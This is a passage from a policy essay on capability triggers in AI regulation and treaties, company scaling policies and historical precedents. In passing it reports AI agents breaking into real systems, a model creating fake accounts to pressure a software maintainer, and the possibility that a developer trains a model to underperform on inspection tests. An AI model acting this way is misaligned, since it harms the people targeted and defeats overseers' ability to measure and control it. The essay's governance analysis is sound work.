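O'Keefe and Frazier would allow the tool a 1 per cent error rate, but most of its warnings could be false if dangerous models are rare. Among 1,000 models of which one is dangerous, it would wrongly flag about ten, so a flagged model would have about a one in eleven chance of being dangerous. The bigger problem is that the tool may arrive too late. A law could avoid this by starting the obligations when either the tool or a dangerous capability arrives, whichever is first. Small developers would then have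 no obligations until compliance was cheap, unless somebody showed that their models were dangerous.

Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Many of the dangers come from how a company works, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally, and these are hard to regulate one model at a time. A test based on research spending also keeps working as algorithms improve, because a company that spends billions of dollars a year stays covered even if no single training run is very large.

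Anthropic's proposal would cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing, if its models passed the compute threshold, because a company can qualify on either revenue or spending. The July FRONTIER text would not require the same laboratory to have a safety framework, because a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Yet outsiders may know least about a laboratory that has no products and does all its work in private.

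Regulating companies can't replace a capability trigger, because a big budget doesn't make a model dangerous and a small company may fine-tune a dangerous one. But a law can work well if it uses company criteria to define who is covered and a capability trigger to determine when those companies' obligations begin.

### A model clause, tested on Anthropic

The following clause combines these ideas for automated AI research, the capability that is hardest to measure.

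> 1. This Act covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
> 2. Every six months, a licensed tester measures how fast the company's best models, including unreleased ones, have improved over the past year. The tester uses the index in the Schedule and compares the result with the company's own rate from March 2024 to October 2025.
> 3. The Secretary must find that the trigger has been met unless the tester rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate has doubled. The Secretary may reject the tester's report for stated reasons and order another.
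> 4. The duties in Part 2 begin 30 days after the finding. If the Secretary has not decided within 45 days of the report, the duties begin provisionally on the next day.
> 5. The Secretary may by rule replace the index with a better measure of capability, including one of a different kind.
> 6. The duties end when two successive reports rule out a doubling.

Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a hard case because the evidence was close to the threshold. METR's estimate from the company's own index was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a doubling was possible and the duties would begin. They would not begin if the law required proof of a doubling. The clause also avoids an argument about causes. METR thought that AI explained about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but nobody can prove such a figure in court. The drawback is that a company could meet the trigger just by buying many more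 chips.

Leaving the method open would be a serious gap, because the same index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. The Schedule would have to specify the method as well as the index, and provide a substitute baseline for companies too new to have a record from 2024.

People who doubt the danger would notice that the clause names a doubling but would often apply well before one. If the tester's interval is proportionally as wide as METR's, a company can exclude a doubling only when its central estimate is below about 1.36. Applying early is tolerable if the duties in Part 2 are light, such as a short waiting period, but a halt should need stronger evidence. If the law required the whole interval to be above two, a halt would begin at a central estimate of about 2.5.

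Anthropic could dispute the tester's figures in court, but it would have trouble arguing that the Secretary had invented the rule, because Congress chose the threshold and the duties, as in Field v. Clark, and paragraph 5 expressly allows a different kind of measure. The government keeps the final decision because the Secretary can reject the report.

The clause works least well when research speeds up suddenly. Suppose research at a company with no earlier acceleration becomes four times as fast overnight. The one-year average passes 1.36 after about six weeks, but the next report may be six months away, and the decision and notice can take another two and a half months. The duties could therefore begin almost ten months after the speed-up. Monthly reports would cut the delay to about five months.

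## Could countries agree on capability triggers by treaty?

Under the model clause for an American law, the Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision on whether a company has met the trigger. No official has that authority over both the United States and China, so a treaty between them has to work without such an official. It also has to overcome each government's fear of stopping while its rival carries on.

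### Why rivals have to be able to see the trigger

Suppose a government values a halt that both countries observe at 10, a halt that only it observes at −30, and no halt at 0. It thinks its rival would cheat with a probability of 40 per cent. Without inspections, agreeing to halt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so the government refuses. If inspectors would catch half of all cheating early enough for it to resume at no loss, agreeing is worth 0. If they would catch four-fifths, it is worth 3.6.

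A treaty's trigger therefore has to be visible to rivals as well as accurate, and a crude measure both sides can observe may be more useful than a precise test that only one side believes. This helps explain why treaty proposals rely so heavily on training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that large training runs need conspicuous data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

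Proposals differ widely on how much compute should trigger oversight. Those reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

### Who tests, and what if a government denies the result?

Government AI safety institutes are the obvious choice to run the tests, but they may be able to run the most sensitive ones only on models from their own country. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's results for American models. That institute isn't independent of the US government, even if it is independent of the companies it tests.

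Letting the rival's inspectors test the model would solve that problem, but they might learn how it works or help someone steal it. The test results are sensitive too. A full report on a model's hacking ability could show a rival which attacks to try, but without the report the rival couldn't check the verdict on whether the model meets the trigger. A treaty could send the full report to a small joint team and only the verdict to the two governments.

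A government could still deny that its companies had crossed the threshold, perhaps sincerely. Reasonable methods gave very different estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, so two governments could read the same data and disagree about whether its pace had doubled. If both must agree that a trigger has been met, the leading country can block the finding, but if either can declare it alone, the trailing country has a reason to raise false alarms. As one compromise, a joint panel's finding could take effect for 60 days unless both governments reject it.

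The treaty also has to settle whose obligations begin when a model meets the trigger. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If each country halts only when its own models meet the trigger, American companies stop first and Chinese companies can catch up to the threshold. If a model from either country halts both, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts. China therefore has good reason to prefer the first rule, and the United States the second.

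### How to check without exposing secrets

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. Their instruments measured the plutonium behind a barrier and showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the plutonium met agreed criteria such as a minimum mass. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

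An AI version might use a sealed computer that both sides had examined. The host country would load its model, the inspectors would load a secret test, and both sides would see only whether the score exceeded the threshold. But the host could train the model to do badly, and the inspectors couldn't try the different prompts and extra training that might expose this. The host could also load a weaker model instead of its best one.

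Inspectors would therefore have to account for the country's chips as well as test its models. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and inspectors can't explain what 1 per cent of them are doing. Those 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days.

Belfield describes a proposal for checking whether chips are in use without revealing what they are computing. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Scholefield and colleagues consider such hardware methods the least feasible for now. They rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by remote sensing and then inspections. Those methods can find a data centre, but they can't show what a model can do.

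### Four proposed agreements

The proposal that most resembles a capability-triggered rule is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory. Under the original version, published in TIME in late 2024, signatories would halt "any potentially unsafe training" once AI came too close to escaping human control. Safety institutes would set that threshold. Developers could still build general-purpose models if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. Nobody could show this by observation alone, since 95 per cent confidence would require about 150,000 years of operation without a failure.

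The longer version by Scholefield and colleagues adds duties that apply whether or not a model has been found dangerous. Models above a compute threshold would need audits during development, and their developers would need security and governance audits. States would monitor the chip supply. Only the pause depends on a finding of danger. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but states must pause development only if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. This wording leaves unclear what happens when an institute is unsure, which is the most likely result of testing.

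The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. They also agreed that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these.

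Most of these lines describe capabilities, but the statement left the tests and cut-offs for later work. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took over a simulated corporate network. Before deciding whether that crossed the cyberattack line, governments would have to agree on whether a simulation counts and how much damage is serious.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict AI from the start. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^24 operations. Better algorithms would steadily make smaller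 runs more dangerous, so the draft would also restrict some research. Only lifting the restrictions would be conditional, and that might require years of success in alignment research.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also begins with restraint. In this scenario, which the group recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can verify what those companies do. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since signing it, for instance with kill switches that the rival controls, so they gain less by leaving.

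| Proposal | What begins at once | What waits for a finding | Who makes the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a compute threshold, chip monitoring | A pause in a model's development | Safety institutes, with states enforcing the pause |
| Beijing red lines | Registration of large models and training runs | Bans on systems that cross a line | Left open |
| MIRI draft | A ban on large training runs, limits on research, chip monitoring | Lifting the restrictions | A council led by the United States and China |
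| Plan A | Joint limits on frontier development | Permission to go further | Each government for its own companies, with others able to verify |

### How nuclear inspectors use a threshold

The IAEA has long worked with an agreed number, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency bases its inspection goals on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

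The 8 kg figure for plutonium determines how much diverted material inspectors must be able to detect. It doesn't trigger a country's obligations, because states without nuclear weapons promise from the outset not to divert any material to bombs. Critics have long argued that 8 kg is too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. The figure has still been useful because everyone measures against the same one.

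Even plutonium is hard to measure. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, through measurement error alone. The agency therefore uses cameras and seals as well as accounts. An AI inspectorate would need similar extra checks, and yearly visits would be far too rare because the training run in the earlier example lasts only 29 days.

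An AI threshold would also need constant revision. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and on slowly changing engineering, but the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 1.3 kg in one year and to about 220 grams in two.

North Korea shows how a country can leave a treaty rather than comply with it. In 1992, inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the discrepancy early, but no one had the power to make North Korea comply.

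### The naval treaty's escalator clause

The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans changed their new battleships to 16-inch guns. The British had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them to avoid delay.

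The treaty's escalator clause dealt with larger violations. If a country outside the treaty built or ordered a ship that exceeded the limits, any member could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The members then had three months to consult on how to keep the departures small.

Tonnage and gun size are much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities, but the members still couldn't see what was in Japan's shipyards. In February 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it was observing the limits, but Japan declined to give any information. They treated that refusal, along with reports of larger ships, as enough reason to invoke the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. An AI treaty could count a refusal to admit inspectors as evidence that a country had crossed the threshold.

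The response was late and too small. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. But the members at least did not have to choose between keeping the old limit and abandoning limits.

An escalator clause would make an AI treaty easier to sign, because countries would not have to keep limiting themselves while an outsider overtook them. The clause may also make them safer if the main danger is that a rival will use a powerful model against them, since they could match the rival. But if the main danger is that nobody can control such a model, building a second one makes things worse, and the clause would release countries from their limits when those limits were most needed.

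### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

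The channel is for warning the other side about serious incidents. But two days before the leaders' next meeting, there was no public account of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also responds to events rather than capabilities. Washington would have something to report if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, but it might have nothing to report if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a virus.

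The dialogue could do more for capability triggers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended limited sharing of this kind in July. Shared methods would be progress, because two governments can't agree on a threshold until they measure the same thing in the same way. However, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

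Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what these are. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule applies however capable the AI is. Three days before the meeting, the United States moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

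### Would governments sign a conditional treaty?

The best argument for a conditional treaty is that countries would give up little by signing one today. The Existential Risk Observatory wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level at which people might lose control, so the treaty would not affect it. Governments that doubted the danger could sign and expect never to have to halt anything.

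That argument has weakened since then. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so a treaty with a similar trigger might apply almost immediately. Verification also has to be in place before anyone meets the trigger, or neither side will believe the other's claims. The equipment should be affordable, since Plan A estimates that it would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent as much as each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for one that costs $50 billion. But governments would have to admit a rival's inspectors from the beginning, even if the dangerous capability never arrived, and they may object to the inspectors much more than to the expense.

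The main argument against the treaty is that powerful states won't let someone else decide when they must stop. Criticising Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the deal. The nuclear precedent supports this view. IAEA inspectors report their findings, but a board of governments judges them, and only the UN Security Council can impose binding penalties. The United States and China can both veto those penalties, and as recognised nuclear powers, neither has to open its weapons programme to the IAEA.

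However, rivals have accepted intrusive checks when both sides controlled the process. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. The inspectors counted missiles, and each government decided for itself how to respond to the findings.

A treaty that let safety institutes order a halt in both countries therefore seems very unlikely. A more plausible treaty would have the institutes report when a model met the trigger and let each government decide what to do. This would give people who fear the danger much less than they want, because a leader who disliked the finding could ignore it. But the other government would know and could stop observing its own limits, which would give the leader some reason not to ignore the finding.

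The two governments could start with shared tests and records of large chip clusters, which are useful even if they never agree on a halt. According to an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, the countries have considerable room to cooperate on assessing non-military risks. Scholefield and colleagues think governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, which is partly why they recommend incident reporting. If they are right, the channel agreed in September could do more to build support for a treaty than to enforce one.

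## Have rules of this kind been kept once their triggers were reached?

No treaty has yet tested a capability trigger, but AI companies have been reaching their own triggers since May 2025. They have usually added the safeguards they promised, often before they were sure the model needed them, but they have been much less willing to keep promises to stop.

### Biological triggers in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its protections for models that might help people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. The protections were ready on the day of release, and Anthropic announced no delay.

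Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), people who want a weapon are more likely to get at an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. That is plausible, but a lack of time may also have been a reason. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that some people at Anthropic thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, thinks protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. An essay published on the day of the release was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling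 on its safety commitments*.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them, but the tests were inconclusive. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but could no longer make a good case that it was low. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

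OpenAI gave a month's notice before its first biological trigger was reached. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), it said it expected coming models to reach its "High" level and promised not to release one until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It was already running early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it considered below that level, and had used the experience to fix problems in its human reviews.

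In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as "High". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports mixed evidence. The model did no better than earlier ones on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model across it. The safeguards began at launch, and OpenAI announced no delay. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, notes that OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards to argue that a system was safe, instead of on the system's lack of dangerous abilities. OpenAI soon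 gave its *GPT-5* reasoning model the same classification, again as a precaution.

Google DeepMind's tests use an earlier trigger, an "alert threshold" set to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. On 1 August 2025 the company released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, along with the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google DeepMind disclosed in the card that the model might have reached the alert threshold for helping poorly resourced people develop weapons of mass destruction. The public therefore learned of the warning when the model was already on sale.

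Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both later reached the alert threshold for cyber operations. Google judged that neither had reached the critical level, according to a passage from Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card quoted by ConductAtlas. Google may have set the alert threshold low as a precaution. But if a company's models repeatedly reach the alert threshold and the company always decides they are below the critical level, outsiders need to see the evidence for those decisions.

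### Cyber triggers in 2026

OpenAI also warned in advance that its models might reach its cyber trigger. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High". Two months later it released *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the first model it treated as "High", again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

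This time a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without some of the safeguards the trigger required. OpenAI's framework calls for these safeguards to prevent a model with high cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that the release therefore broke California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). A company can therefore agree that a model has met a trigger and still dispute what the trigger requires.

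The "Critical" level was a harder test, because OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several safety experts said the models involved appeared to have reached "Critical". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. OpenAI did not classify those models as "Critical". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in the same month OpenAI split up that team and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere.

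In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, a model still in development that had not taken part in the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tightened security before reaching a final judgement. The Next Web reports that it also slowed the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

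OpenAI then released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists new protections, including stricter isolation of its internal systems and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. The episode is the clearest case so far of a capability trigger slowing a company down, and OpenAI acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But OpenAI itself decided when the model had reached the level and when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

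### Anthropic's trigger for automated research

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to document a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and removed the threshold.

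In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the replacement threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The July text of the policy then required the company to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment and submit its risk reports to outside review. The policy would require a halt only in special circumstances that depend on competitors. Anthropic postponed training its next model and adopted a 14-day waiting period, though neither measure was among the policy's listed requirements.

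### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have qualified their promises in case competitors don't match them. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the exception applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, under which it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* warns that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

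Such a clause lets a company set aside its promise if even one competitor fails to adopt equivalent safeguards. If each of four competitors has an 80 per cent chance of adopting them, and they decide independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that all four will, and so a 59 per cent chance that the company could use the clause.

Anthropic's current policy reverses the default. The old policy required the company to meet a high standard but let it lower that standard if rivals did less, whereas the new one lets it continue unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the catastrophic risk. In either case, Anthropic promises to delay as needed until it can make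 an equally strong argument. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The first condition will seldom hold while several companies are close together at the frontier, and the second fails if even one competitor with such a model can't show it has contained the risk.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was the largest change that any company had made to a framework of this kind.

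| What happened | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Kept | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, the officer responsible for the policy, anonymous reporting by staff, a yearly outside check on procedure |
| Dropped | The commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, the ASL-4 and higher standards, the entry-level research threshold with its required case, nuclear and radiological risks, cyber operations (a capability under assessment without a formal threshold) |
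| Moved from commitments to industry recommendations | Security at about RAND's SL4, strong arguments that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Added | Risk reports every three to six months that also cover some internal models, a public list of non-binding safety goals, outside review in some cases, an effort to match rivals' better safeguards at similar cost |

The pause commitment had been prominent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which began by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

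Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, so it had only a weak case for asking governments or other companies to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels, since RAND considers its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". The company added that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

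Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, a great sacrifice with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Under any capability trigger, a heavier obligation makes the test less trustworthy if the people who run the test also bear the obligation. Nine months after removing the pause commitment, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. The models had improved a great deal by then, but the declaration would have been much harder to make under the old policy.

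Karnofsky also thinks critics misunderstood the original purpose of such policies. He never considered a voluntary pause a core goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy and produce agreement about the risks. The first hope was partly met when Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons help, which he believes it would not have done without something like the policy. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

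Williams and Freund, who published their review with the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had always doubted that it would pause, and concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than leaving one in place that it wouldn't honour. The new reports also explain why the company decides to continue. No other leading developer was then doing this in a structured way.

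Being open about the change is an improvement, but it doesn't restore what people who feared the danger were offered. They had accepted a delay in return for a promise that developers would stop if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic withdrew that promise before it had declared any of the higher thresholds crossed. It therefore didn't break the rule, but for someone who had relied on the promise, the result is much the same as if it had.

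### Would the triggers of 2020 have fired already?

Some critics propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, based on what people would have written in 2020 if asked when AI developers should stop. One likely answer is that developers should pause if an AI system appears to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. Models have since done this. In July 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The critics conclude that companies should pause now, at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are necessary. They think a pause should begin when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly met every condition.

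The reply is that people in 2020 would have chosen poor triggers. A weak model can deceive someone without being able to do much damage, and a pause at that point would have prevented little harm while delaying research on the later models from which people learned about the problem. Anthropic made a mistake of this kind in 2023, when it made a model's ability to survive and copy itself a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that would lead to more testing and faster preparation.

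That example supports the reply, but it also shows why the critics are suspicious: as a capability gets closer, people learn more about it, but they also gain more from deciding that it's harmless. A good test is whether the reason for dismissing the old trigger applies to the case at hand. "The model is too weak to do damage" was a good reason for the chatbots of 2023 but is a poor one for agents that have broken into real companies. The retroactive argument is therefore much stronger support for the view that companies should explain each abandoned trigger than for the view that all the old triggers were right.

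### Bank capital

American banking law has used triggers for more than three decades. In 1991 GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 72 cases of unsafe banking and found that regulators should have been tougher in 37. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks. Later that year, Congress introduced "prompt corrective action", which ties restrictions to a bank's capital (its own funds, which absorb losses). A bank that falls below the required ratio must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity drops to 2 per cent of assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or a similar process.

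Regulators mostly followed the rule. In the cases GAO reviewed in 2007, they identified the weak banks, required plans, and closed or sold those that couldn't recover. The financial crisis was a much harder test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion, an average of a little under $200 million each.

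The rule had done little to reduce those losses. A bank's capital usually falls only after problems appear in its loans, earnings or management, and by then it may be too late to save the bank, according to GAO findings quoted in American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*. GAO had noticed this lag in 1991, before Congress chose capital as the trigger. In the same article, an official at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, accepted that the rule didn't prevent losses but defended it as a way to close failing banks promptly and consistently.

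### Deficit targets and unemployment

In December 1985, Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman Act, which set a falling limit on the federal deficit, from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. The Act required automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit was too far above the limit. The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That summer the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it gave the decision to the head of the GAO, whom Congress could remove. In 1987, Congress gave the decision to the White House budget office and postponed the zero target to 1993.

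By the autumn of 1990, the law required cuts of about $85 billion, roughly a third of the spending they covered. Congress replaced the targets with spending caps and a rule that new measures must not add to the deficit. The deficit for that fiscal year was $221 billion, more than twice the revised target of $100 billion. Because the trigger relied on forecasts, optimistic assumptions could postpone the cuts, and the law didn't require further cuts if the deficit turned out larger than forecast.

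In December 2012, the Federal Reserve said it would keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent and expected inflation stayed below a set limit. Unemployment then fell faster than the Fed had forecast, to 6.7 per cent a year later, partly because some people had stopped looking for work. The Fed then said rates would probably stay near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent. In March 2014 it dropped the number, which was no longer a good measure of what it cared about, and said it would consider a wide range of information. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 per cent. This did not break its promise, because it had always described 6.5 per cent as a threshold for considering an increase.

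### What the rules that held had in common

| Rule | Who could change it | Could outsiders see the breach? | Cost to whoever had to act | Did the measure lead the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Anthropic | Only with its help | Moderate | Yes, because doubt was enough | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | OpenAI | Only with its help | A slower release and more security | Disputed | Kept, by OpenAI's own account |
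| Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic | Only with its help | Possibly ruinous | It was meant to | Dropped in advance |
| Bank capital | Congress | Yes, in regular accounts | Low for regulators, ruinous for the bank | No | Mostly kept, but too late to prevent losses |
| Gramm-Rudman | Congress | Yes, in published forecasts | Very high by 1990 | Yes, but the forecasts were unreliable | Revised, then abandoned |
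| Fed threshold | The Fed | Yes, every month | Risk of slowing the recovery | Partly, but it became misleading | Replaced by judgement |

Whether a rule was kept seems to depend most on who could rewrite it, though six well-known cases can't prove a general law. Banks could not rewrite the capital rule, and regulators applied it even when that meant closing them. Congress, the Fed and Anthropic could rewrite their own rules, and did so as the thresholds came closer.

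The burden of a rule matters mainly when it falls on the people who decide whether to follow it. Congress accepted cuts of $11.7 billion but not $85 billion. Anthropic made a company-wide effort to meet the ASL-3 standard but would not promise to stop alone. Bank closures are different because regulators make the decision and the bank's owners lose everything.

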